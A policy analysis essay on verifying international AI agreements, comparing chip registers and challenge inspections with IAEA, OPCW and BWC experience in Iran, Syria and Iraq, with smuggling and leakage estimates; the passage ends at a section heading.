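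Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The only inspections in the previous quarter were at the Bushehr power station, as Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Western governments say there is no technical obstacle to the inspectors' return. Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

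Outside analysts are again monitoring mountain sites in Iran. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* identifies a tunnel complex at Pickaxe Mountain as a possible place for Iran to rebuild its centrifuge programme, from making components to enriching uranium. Satellite images show activity around the tunnels, but they cannot show whether Iran has centrifuge rotors to install there.

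### Chips compared with centrifuges

A chip register would copy the rotor count, and in some respects it would start from a stronger position.

| | Gas centrifuges | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Parts worth counting | Rotor tubes and bellows | Processors, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging |
| Who can make them | Many states, if Kemp is right | A few firms, plus a growing Chinese industry |
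| Equipment for making them | Machine tools that fit in a workshop | Lithography machines weighing over 100 tonnes |
| Lawful customers | A handful of enrichment companies | Thousands of firms, universities and governments |
| Material the machines consume | Uranium, which inspectors can weigh | None, only electricity and data |
| After a successful violation | The product is a material, and more of it takes more work | The product is a file, and copies are free |

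Zippe built his centrifuge with a small team in two years, but no small team could build an H100 in that time. Koopmanschap and Barten think that secret factories cannot make frontier AI chips today and probably will not be able to for some years. For now, Kemp's objection therefore applies much less to chips than to centrifuges, although Rosner's point about computing suggests that it will apply more over time.

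Lawful demand for chips is the greater difficulty. In Iran, inspectors could treat any unexplained centrifuge rotor as a serious matter. With a chip register, they would have to track millions of chips through resellers, repairs, bankruptcies and scrapyards, and a few hundred missing chips would usually be a clerical error. Miscounts would also be harder to catch. If the IAEA miscounts centrifuges, it can still try to account for the uranium. An inspector who miscounts chips can only measure power use and data traffic, and must first know where the chips are.

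Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assessed whether 24 of the IAEA's tools could work for AI. One is the physical inventory listing, in which a facility lists its nuclear material by type, quantity, form and location. The IAEA compares these lists with its own measurements to check whether any material is missing. The equivalent for a data centre would be a confidential report of every chip, server, memory unit and networking device. Krawec considers the idea sound but currently hard to implement, because no international body has the power to demand such reports.

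A voluntary scheme could start sooner. Some states voluntarily give the IAEA extra trade data, including shipping routes and exports of uranium ore concentrate, and they may report monthly or quarterly instead of once a year. Krawec applies this model mainly to what AI developers publish about their systems, but it would suit chip exports at least as well. Inspectors would learn about the legitimate trade, leaving a smaller remainder that is easier to investigate.

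### Export controls and smuggling

Today's controls are American export rules meant to slow China down. They do not verify an agreement, but they show how chips would escape a register.

In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China based on their computing speed and the speed of links between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions with slower links that it could sell legally. The United States restricted those chips too a year later, but by then many had reached China, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Controls on precursors have the same problem, because sellers have a reason to make something just outside the list.

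Other chips went to China illegally. In December 2025 US prosecutors announced a case against a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, or about 5,000 chips at roughly $31,000 each, partly by putting false labels on the goods. Khan's network used similar methods, but the chip smugglers needed no unusual cover story, because the countries the chips passed through buy the same goods for ordinary data centres. Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling into China through 2025 equals roughly 1.4 to 8 per cent of the world's stock of AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents.

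Chips can also be diverted at the chokepoint itself. US rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei, but it made large numbers of processor dies that ended up in Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, more than two million by one outside estimate. The orders apparently came through Sophgo, a Chinese design company, which has denied doing business with Huawei. TSMC could have reported its production accurately and still listed the wrong customer, so a register would have to follow each die until an inspector had seen it in a declared data centre.

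Koopmanschap and Barten accept that acquiring chips outside the system, for example during transport, becomes easier when a violation requires fewer of them. They still argue that tracking does not break down at any particular cluster size, because inspectors follow chips individually. That is true if the register accounts for every chip, but if some are missing, tracking breaks down at a cluster size that depends on how many.

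### Chinese chips

How much Chinese-made chips would weaken a register depends on how many there are. In November 2026, Epoch AI published *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a detailed study of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest sites using these chips. Cottier and Bye estimated from the cooling equipment in satellite images that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to their computers. They used signs such as moving fans and condensing vapour to identify which buildings were running. From Huawei's estimated chip sales, they inferred that the three in operation probably held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs.

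A 910C does about three quarters of the work of an H100, so the total came to 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Only two other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye reviewed were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

The gap at the frontier will probably widen. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Horinger site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued for another 15 months, the largest site would have nearly five million H100-equivalents, and Horinger would have about 3 per cent of that capacity.

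Huawei's main shortage is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's usable supply is 73 times Huawei's in 2026 and will be 11 times Huawei's in 2028, as Chinese production grows. By then, the performance of each chip will account for more of Huawei's shortfall, because Huawei cannot get beyond manufacturing processes of the 5 to 7 nanometre class. Even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Smaller Chinese designers are also improving. DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) reports that Iluvatar CoreX has published results in which its Tiangai 300 beats Nvidia's H200 on selected measures. However, companies choose their own benchmarks, and better designs would still need scarce memory.

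A change in American export policy could increase China's computing power faster than Chinese chipmakers can. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Bessent said in November that Chinese firms had ordered few of the Nvidia chips they were allowed to buy, which suggests that exports did not reach that scale. Inspectors would find imported chips easier to account for than Chinese ones, since imports would at least arrive with a serial number and a foreign sales record.

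This is reassuring for an agreement about the moving frontier, because a country with a few per cent of the leader's capacity cannot secretly overtake it. It is less reassuring for an agreement about a fixed capability. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, Horinger could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 36 days. Its chips would also be enough for more than 300 sites with 240 H100-equivalents each.

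Outsiders also do not know what is there nearly as precisely as a register requires. Even for Horinger, a well-studied site, the 90 per cent interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, a range over 400 times the 240 that a violator might need in a few years. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and Horinger accounts for about 11 per cent of them. Published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), which itself counts more than 1,000 facilities. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds that Washington cannot know how China uses its chips unless sellers and cloud companies have to identify their customers.

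If China joined an agreement, inspectors could count its chips at the factory, as they could in other countries. Chinese production is also concentrated, and counting memory chips would be as useful there as in South Korea. But Beijing is building its chip industry to escape American controls, and it would have to open that industry to inspectors and show a rival where its bottlenecks are.

### How much leakage a register can stand

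Suppose the world makes P chips a year, measured in H100-equivalents, and a fraction q of them escapes the register. If a violation takes N chips today and r times fewer each year, then the escaped chips are enough for one when

qPt = N / r^t.

The table assumes production of ten million chips a year, a violation that needs 100,000 chips today, and inspectors who have found every existing chip at the start.

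| Share of new chips that escapes | If the need stays at 100,000 | If the need falls threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1 year | 7 months |
| 0.1 per cent | 10 years | 1.6 years |
| 0.01 per cent | 100 years | 3.1 years |

If the compute needed for a training run stays fixed, chip tracking that is ten times better works for ten times as long, but if the compute needed falls, the same improvement adds only one to one and a half years. An agreement about the moving frontier would hold up much better than either column suggests. If the largest runs keep needing about five times as much compute each year, leaked chips never catch up with them, even if 1 per cent of chips leak.

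The calculation pessimistically assumes that a single violator obtains every escaped chip. In practice smugglers serve many customers, and a violator who tried to gather 100,000 escaped chips would attract attention. Gathering 240 would be much less conspicuous, and with 0.01 per cent leakage that many would escape in about three months.

In another respect, the calculation is too optimistic, because no register would begin with a complete count. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million H100-equivalents are unaccounted for, ten times what the violation in the table needs on the first day. Those chips will wear out, but many will work for years, and better algorithms may make an ageing chip more useful to a violator than it was when new. If the parties later suspended the register for a year, as Iran suspended rotor monitoring, another ten million H100-equivalents could leave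 the factories unrecorded, and inspectors would have no way to reconstruct where they went.

A chip register is worth building while a few firms make nearly all the chips, and during that time it can support limits on the largest projects. For a capability that needs thousands of chips, it provides some delay and some evidence. Once a few hundred chips are enough, the ordinary errors in even an honestly kept register would exceed that number.

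Counting hardware does not track algorithms or model weights. Khan's customers could not use his stolen centrifuge drawings until they had obtained rotors, magnets and uranium, whereas someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. The United States issued an export control on the weights of the most advanced closed models in January 2025, but withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply. Under such a rule, the government could punish a company that sold weights abroad, and laboratories might guard their weights better, but no one could recall weights that a developer had already published.

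## Inspections on suspicion and the secrets they expose

Chip registers, export licences and routine visits all miss an undeclared site filled with unrecorded chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention's negotiators also expected undeclared sites, so they gave every member state the right to demand a challenge inspection of a place it suspects. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article IX*, the right covers "any facility or location" under another member's control, however little of a chemical it holds. A similar rule for AI would apply even if a violation needed only a few chips.

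### From request to report

The accusing state sends its request simultaneously to the OPCW's Director-General and Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states. The request names the country, an airport or other point of entry, the type of site and the suspected violation, and includes the information behind the suspicion. The accuser can initially withhold the exact location, but the host must receive it at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the point of entry.

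The Council can stop the inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. It has 12 hours to decide, and three quarters of its 41 members, or 31, must vote against the inspection, so a member that abstains or misses the meeting in effect supports it. The accusing and accused states cannot take part. In the UN Security Council, by contrast, a single permanent member can veto action.

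The inspectors, who may not come from the accusing country or the host country, then travel to the site. The accuser has already drawn a perimeter at least 10 metres outside the buildings it suspects, and the host may propose a larger one around it. The deadlines below come from the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
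| Host learns the location | At least 12 hours before inspectors land |
| Host starts recording vehicles that leave | 12 hours after they land |
| Inspectors reach the perimeter | 36 hours after they land |
| Host lets them inside | 108 hours after they land |
| Inspection ends | After 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more |
| Inspectors submit a preliminary report | 72 hours after they return |
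| Host receives a draft of the final report | 20 days after the inspection |

A host that uses all the time allowed can therefore wait five days after learning the location before it lets inspectors in, which is as much warning as most chemical plants get before a routine visit. At plants the state has declared in the treaty's stricter categories, however, inspectors must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of landing, and a briefing can delay entry by three hours at most. The longest delays are possible at undeclared sites, where inspectors most need surprise.

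While they wait, inspectors can photograph traffic at the exits and take air and soil samples from a strip up to 50 metres wide around the perimeter. They may check departing lorries, but not people or private cars. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes a workshop where 28 experts from eight countries talked through an imaginary inspection and noticed that staff could drive incriminating documents out of the gate.

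Once inspectors are inside, managed access lets the host hide unrelated secrets while they investigate the accusation. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers or ask inspectors to choose a random sample of rooms. It may also limit chemical tests to whether a listed substance is present. If it hides something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it hid is unrelated to the accusation, perhaps by lifting part of a cover.

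The final report describes what the inspectors found and how much access they had. The Council considers whether the host broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did abuse that right, it may have to pay some of the cost.

### Why no state has asked for one

No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, 28 years after the treaty took effect, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The OPCW had instead sent ad hoc missions to Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and Britain after chemical attacks or threats of them. In October 2025, the OPCW (2025) told its Council that its staff cannot start any investigation unless a state asks.

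Some governments say that the right to demand a search deters violations even though nobody uses it. This is hard to test, because there would be no requests whether every state complied or every state had given up on the procedure. Syria's case counts against the claim. In May 2026 inspectors reported dozens of undeclared chemical munitions there, including aerial bombs and rockets, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Syria had joined the treaty in 2013, and for most of the time since, any other member could have demanded a search. The inspectors got in because a new Syrian government supported their work.

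The political drawbacks of requesting an inspection are a better explanation. Tucker's experts listed several. The accused state may retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser's own sites. The accuser has to justify its suspicion, which can expose an informant or a tapped phone line. Many countries would also take offence at a challenge made without private consultations, but consultations would alert a violator to remove the evidence.

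Commentators have suggested several occasions for a first challenge inspection request. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, considered one after a 2018 gas attack killed about 43 people in Douma. Al-Bab's *Syria faces chemical weapons deadline* (2020) raised the possibility of one in Russia after the first poisoning of Alexei Navalny. Governments have preferred public pressure. In March 2026, for example, the UK government's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* accused Russia of habitually using prohibited chemicals and urged Sudan to publish the results of its own investigation.

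A search that finds nothing could also help a violator, which can present the inspectors' report as proof of innocence. Tucker's experts thought that a violator would almost certainly refuse entry to a building full of chemical shells, because refusal would do it less damage than discovery. North Korea did something similar in 1993, when it refused the IAEA's demand for a special inspection of two undeclared sites and then announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

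Logically, the report would prove much less than that. If the accuser puts the chance of a violation at p, and inspectors would find proof of a real violation with probability d, then after an empty search the chance of a violation is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If the probability of a violation (p) is 50 per cent and the chance that an inspection would detect it (d) is 30 per cent, an inspection that finds nothing lowers the probability of a violation only to 41 per cent. The accuser remains almost as suspicious as before, and has taken the full political damage of requesting the inspection for a 15 per cent chance of finding proof. The low chance of success and the political damage together explain why states have not requested these inspections better than deterrence does. The ad hoc missions support this view, because states have been willing to use OPCW inspectors where the host government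 would cooperate.

The procedure has also been neglected. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not designated a point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had given the OPCW no information about radio frequencies. Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that in November 2026 the OPCW lacked a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid.

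An AI agreement could make inspections politically easier to request by giving each side a fixed number a year, which it could use without accusing anyone. New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed each side up to 18 a year. But those inspections covered declared bases, and a government would find it harder to accept a quota of visits to any building its rival chose.

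### Access that reassures also exposes

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site, and every visit was also an opportunity to spy. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than the results of a technical calculation.

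Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, builds on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use the trade-off between transparency and security to explain why arms control is so rare. Each side needs enough access to see that the other complies, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the other could exploit in a war. If one side needs more access than the other can safely give, they cannot agree, even when limits would benefit both.

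Iraq's experience shows that the fear of spying can be reasonable. UN inspectors searched the country for banned weapons in the 1990s, and in 1999 newspapers reported that American intelligence had used their work to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. British officials encountered a milder form of this problem in a practice challenge inspection. The person playing the accuser's observer had a list of secrets to find out, so the hosts shut him in a small room. He then called a press conference to accuse them of hiding evidence.

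Vaynman later studied which technologies make the trade-off worst. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) rates 24 military technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it between the two. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely it is used, the more an inspector could learn beyond whether a state is complying. Some technologies changed category over time, so the 24 technologies yield 29 cases.

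| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. States could check limits mainly with satellites. | 16 cases, including warships and combat aircraft. States agreed many limits, with restricted inspections or none. |
| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Agreements were possible, sometimes with intrusive inspections of a narrow range of activities. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. States reached almost no agreements. |

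The exception in the last group is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate and which Vaynman and Volpe consider badly flawed. Chemical technology is an awkward case because few military units use chemical weapons, but chemical companies are widespread. Those companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets.

The most persuasive evidence comes from technologies that changed category. In 1964, American and Soviet negotiators tried to freeze the number of missiles each country had. Both countries then used the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and space flight. The United States wanted extensive inspections to tell the two apart, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union kept its missiles in silos and used larger, different rockets for space flight. The United States stopped asking for inspections,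 and the two countries agreed on limits.

Arms control for satellites became harder to verify over time. The purpose of early satellites was fairly obvious, and in 1967 the superpowers agreed to keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit without requiring inspections. Later spacecraft could approach a satellite either to repair it or to wreck it. Armed forces and businesses also came to depend on satellites for many tasks, which made inspection riskier. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

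Relations between the superpowers changed over the same years, so technology was not the only influence. Five cases are also a small sample, and Vaynman and Volpe did the rating themselves.

### Where AI falls on the two scales

AI is already widely used, and a large data centre may serve chatbot customers, drug researchers and an intelligence agency. Daley notes that an inspector checking a training limit there could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. AI therefore belongs in the right-hand column of the table for integration, whether or not the hardware chokepoint holds.

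Its place on the other scale depends on what the agreement bans. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of battleships, and governments could check it without inspectors because a battleship, with its guns and armour, was hard to mistake for a merchant ship. A limit on the size of computing clusters has a similar advantage as long as dangerous AI needs very large ones. Outsiders can see a gigawatt data centre even though they cannot see what it is computing, and the limit applies to its size. Such a limit would be close to the group of 16 cases in which states often reached agreement.

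If 240 chips are enough for a violation, inspectors could no longer identify a site by its size. They would have to find out what the chips were doing, and from outside, the banned work would look like ordinary computing. AI would then join cyber weapons and drones in the worst category for verification. An agreement that limits the moving frontier could therefore stay in the better category for years after an agreement that limits a fixed capability had left it.

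The study does not test AI directly. It excludes technologies that can only serve as parts of weapons, improve their performance, support armed forces or help make arms, and AI often does one of these. In a quick rating of excluded examples, Vaynman and Volpe classed semiconductors and high-performance computers as widely used technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. They warn that including the excluded examples would have exaggerated the effect of technology, because states had little to gain from limiting them and never seriously tried.

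They still predict that controls on military AI will face insurmountable problems. They suggest limits on behaviour instead, although governments could then respond only after the damage was done. Their reasoning fits small, scattered AI projects well. The record of past treaties supports it less well, because it offers little evidence about a technology that states had a strong reason to limit but could not easily inspect.

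### Better analysis, less room to agree

Better technology may ease the trade-off, since good software can draw firm conclusions from less data, but Daley argues that it can also make the trade-off worse. He imagines an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set size. Even brief compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outage records could reveal how reliable a country's computers are. The other side could store the data and analyse it years later with better AI.

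A government that fears spying will release less data, so its rival will be less sure that it is complying. The rival then asks for more access, and opponents of the agreement at home use the remaining doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive monitoring, which revives the fear of spying. Daley's historical example is a real technique for muffling a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a complete test ban assumed that this would be easy and called the ban unverifiable, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to do in secret.

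Suppose a verifier needs power readings from at least 40 racks of chips to be confident, and the host will release readings from at most 60. They can settle anywhere between 40 and 60. New software then lets the verifier reach the same confidence with 20 racks, but also lets it work out the host's research schedule from more than 15. The host will now release at most 15, so no agreement is possible. If the host could safely release 30, the software would make an agreement easier to accept, because each side would have to give up less.

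Better analysis can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether the access a verifier needs falls faster than the access a host can tolerate. Daley has no measurements that settle this, and he claims only that a stronger monitor *can* leave less room for agreement. He also assumes that both governments want advance warning of each other's projects. A country that expected a short lead in AI to become permanent would have good reason to refuse even discreet monitoring.

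### Showing compliance without showing everything

British officials concluded from their trial inspections that no building is too sensitive for some form of access. Tucker's experts were less enthusiastic about managed access, which they thought mainly helps the host. In their hypothetical case, the host let inspectors choose 5 of a laboratory's 15 rooms at random. If one room held the evidence, the inspectors would miss it two times in three. Some of the experts would have let the inspectors walk past all the open doors before choosing.

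Chemical inspectors also have "blinding" software, which hides part of a test result to protect trade secrets. At its strictest setting, it shows only whether a substance from the treaty's most dangerous category is present, so the chemist cannot tell how closely the sample matches the reference, or even whether the machine is working properly. The software also does not report chemicals outside the treaty's lists, so it would miss a new nerve agent.

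Computers are a worse problem because the chemical treaty lets a host cover them and log them off, which would hide the evidence in an AI inspection. In 2002 the OPCW did not recruit forensic computing specialists, but an AI inspectorate would need many. It would also need a way to search a host's files without reading its secrets.

Inspectors could copy a suspect site's drives, seal the copies and take them to a data centre that both sides have checked. There, a program that both sides had examined would search for banned work and release only its conclusion. Harack and colleagues designed their version to work even if developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and even if intelligence agencies used AI for secret work. But their scheme also relies on devices in each data centre, which a hidden site would not have.

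Cryptographers have a stricter way to protect secrets, called a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose Anna wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours. Ben hides them behind his back, decides at random whether to swap them, and shows them again. Anna then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben has strong evidence that the colours differ, but he still does not know which ball is which colour.

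An AI developer could use the same principle. It would give the verifier hashes of its training records, then prove mathematically that the records behind them describe a run below the agreed limit. The verifier would not see the data, the code or the model. Unlike with blinding software, the verifier's chance of accepting a false answer would be known and very small. But producing such proofs has usually taken far more computing than the work being proved. And, like re-running a sample of declared work, the proofs cover only the records that a developer submits.

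Daley accepts that a well-designed proof can limit what the exchange itself reveals, but says it doesn't determine how much of the remaining risk a government should take. He would require designers to measure what each monitoring channel leaks, including when a rival asks repeatedly or combines the answers with satellite images and hiring data. The inspected side could audit what the inspectors collected and kept. He calls this "filterability". Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would work against a state.

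A simple upper limit on leakage is the number of bits that leave the site. One yes-or-no answer a week carries at most 52 bits a year, while hourly power readings from 1,000 racks, at one byte each, carry up to about 70 million bits a year. The limit doesn't measure how damaging a leak would be, since a single bit could confirm that a secret military project exists. Still, two suspicious governments could calculate the limit separately and compare results, which they could not do with an inspector's promise to forget what he saw.

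### What inspectors could find at a small site

None of these privacy methods helps inspectors find a site. Under the chemical treaty, an accuser is supposed to give a site's coordinates to the nearest second if possible, which is about 31 metres of latitude. A satellite image can provide those coordinates for a large AI campus, but the lead for a few racks in an office block would have to come from an insider, an intercepted message or a suspicious purchase. Mass screening would be a poor substitute, because in the earlier example a test for sites with 100 H100-equivalents gave 100 to 300 false leads for each real one, and no government has yet been willing to make a single challenge under the chemical treaty.

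The treaty's timetable would also be far too slow for AI. An ordinary 10-gigabit connection could send a copy of a trillion-parameter model abroad in under half an hour. If the drives are encrypted, the owner can make them unreadable in seconds by destroying the key. The hardware takes longer to move, but 240 AI cards weigh only a few hundred kilograms. Staff could take them away in private cars, which the chemical rules do not let inspectors search. An AI version of the treaty would have to shorten the notice period from days to hours, have inspectors monitor network cables as well as gates, and treat the destruction of records as a violation.

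What inspectors could establish would depend on the rule they were enforcing. If every AI chip had to be registered, an unregistered one would itself be a violation, and inspectors could check the serial numbers without learning anything about the owner's work. Challenge inspections would work well for this, even at a site with only a few dozen chips.

With gaming cards and other unregistered hardware, inspectors would have to find out what someone had been computing. They would need a witness or the files, which may be gone, and their search would intrude on the owner's other uses of the machines. A purpose-based ban would still give them the legal right to enter. But unless they knew from their lead what to look for as well as where, they would probably find no evidence, and the owner could claim that the inspection had cleared him.

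## The Biological Weapons Convention, a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans a technology based on its purpose and has no inspectors to verify compliance. It has 189 member states (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). An AI agreement could end up in the same position if a violation came to need so little hardware that inspectors couldn't find it.

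### What the treaty contains

Article I forbids members to make or keep germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. This rule is called the general purpose criterion, and the chemical weapons treaty later copied it. A vaccine company may keep anthrax bacteria, but an army may not stockpile them for bombs. As CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains, the rule also covers germs not yet discovered.

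A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. Only Russia has made such a complaint. In 2022 it accused the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine and proposed a commission of inquiry. Russia and China voted for it; the United States, Britain and France voted against; and the other ten Council members abstained. The United States could have vetoed the inquiry even if every other Council member had voted for it.

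The treaty does not require members to declare their laboratories. Britain, which proposed the ban in 1968, accepted that verification was not technically possible. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, largely because officials doubted their military value. It therefore had less reason to insist on inspections.

In 1986 the members agreed to exchange yearly reports, called confidence-building measures, on high-security laboratories, defence research, vaccine plants and unusual disease outbreaks. Only about half of the members submit a report in a typical year, and nobody checks whether the reports are accurate. The Soviet Union submitted reports while running a vast secret weapons programme.

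### Why quantities mean little

Microbes multiply, so a limit on how much a laboratory may store achieves little. Harris points out in *Dual-Use Threats* that a small seed stock can later produce a large amount of a biological agent, and that skilled people can collect most agents from nature.

A culture must double log₂(M/m) times to grow from a mass m to a mass M. Going from one gram to one tonne takes about 20 doublings. At one doubling an hour, that would take less than a day, plus the time workers need to move the culture into larger vessels. If inspectors destroyed 99.9 per cent of a stock, the owner could replace it with ten doublings.

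A stock of microbes is easy to copy, and so is a trained AI model. But using either on a large scale takes something that does not copy itself. Microbes need food, and a model needs chips to run on. In Iraq, UN inspectors uncovered a biological weapons programme by working out how much food for microbes it had bought.

### Growth medium in Iraq

In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The Council created a body of inspectors, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), to deal with everything except the nuclear programme. Iraq first denied having worked on biological weapons, then admitted to a little military research. Inspectors visited a desert plant called Al Hakam in 1991, but Iraq said the plant made animal feed, and the inspectors could not prove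 otherwise.

The breakthrough came from sales records. Foreign governments and suppliers told UNSCOM that in 1988 alone Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq said the medium was for hospitals, which use it to identify infections. But all of Iraq's hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the purchase would have lasted them almost 200 years, but the medium keeps for only about five. It had also arrived in drums of 25 kilograms or more, while hospitals buy small packs because the medium spoils after opening.

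The inspectors then did what an accountant would do:

unexplained medium = imports − documented use − remaining stock.

They could account for about 22 tonnes, which left 17 tonnes missing. Iraq said it had sent the rest to provincial hospitals, where rioters had destroyed it in 1991. In April 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council that it did not accept Iraq's explanations and that Iraq had probably made biological weapons agents. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin at Al Hakam, but insisted that it had never put them into weapons.

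In early August Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. The government expected him to talk, and within two weeks it led inspectors to a chicken farm where it had left more than half a million pages of documents, and admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. It also disclosed production at other sites. The inspectors had shown by accounting alone that Iraq had a programme, but after four years of searching they had not known that it had put biological agents in missile warheads.

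UNSCOM also had powers no state would grant voluntarily. Its inspectors could enter any site, copy documents, question staff, install cameras, and fly over the country in helicopters and an American U-2 spy plane. Iraq misled them for years, even though it could not lawfully refuse them anything and the Council would not let it sell oil freely until they were satisfied.

UNSCOM never accounted for all of the material. Before the 2003 invasion, the American government cited the gap as evidence that Iraq still had biological weapons. The American-led team that searched the country afterwards concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed its stocks in the early 1990s. Missing material is a good reason for suspicion, but lost records and undocumented destruction leave the same gap as a hidden stockpile.

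Iraq's purchase stood out because civilian use was tiny. If it had wanted only a few kilograms of growth medium for a small project, the inspectors would have had nothing to notice. AI chips, by contrast, have an enormous civilian market. If the world makes ten million H100-equivalents a year, a violation that needs 240 takes 0.0024 per cent of one year's output. The same accounting might expose a large secret project in a country with few chips, but it would not expose a small one in the United States or China.

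### Twenty-one ways to check

In 1991, while UNSCOM was starting work, the convention's members set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study whether verification was technically possible. It met four times in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 measures. The right-hand column gives the nearest equivalent for AI.

| VEREX category | Measures | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Monitoring of publications, monitoring of laws, trade and production data, information sharing between states, exchange visits | Research papers, job adverts, chip sales |
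| Data exchange | Declarations | Declared projects and data centres |
| Remote sensing | Satellites, aircraft, ground sensors | The same |
| Inspection from outside the site | Sampling, observation, auditing | Readings from power lines and network cables |
| Visits under agreements between states | Exchange visits | Exchanges between laboratories |
| Inspection inside the site | Interviews, visual inspection, identification of key equipment, auditing, sampling, medical examination | Interviews, chip counts, searches of files, re-running past work |
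| Continuous monitoring | Instruments, resident staff | Meters and taps, resident staff |

The experts asked how well each measure could distinguish banned work from permitted work, what it would cost, and how much it would expose commercial secrets. They found that no single measure could establish whether a state was complying, but combinations of measures could provide useful information. For example, an inspector could compare a declaration with a plant's equipment and accounts.

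Workers who handle a dangerous germ may carry antibodies from vaccination or infection, so a blood test could reveal undeclared work with it. AI has no equivalent medical test, because training a banned model leaves no such trace in the people who do it.

### The protocol that failed

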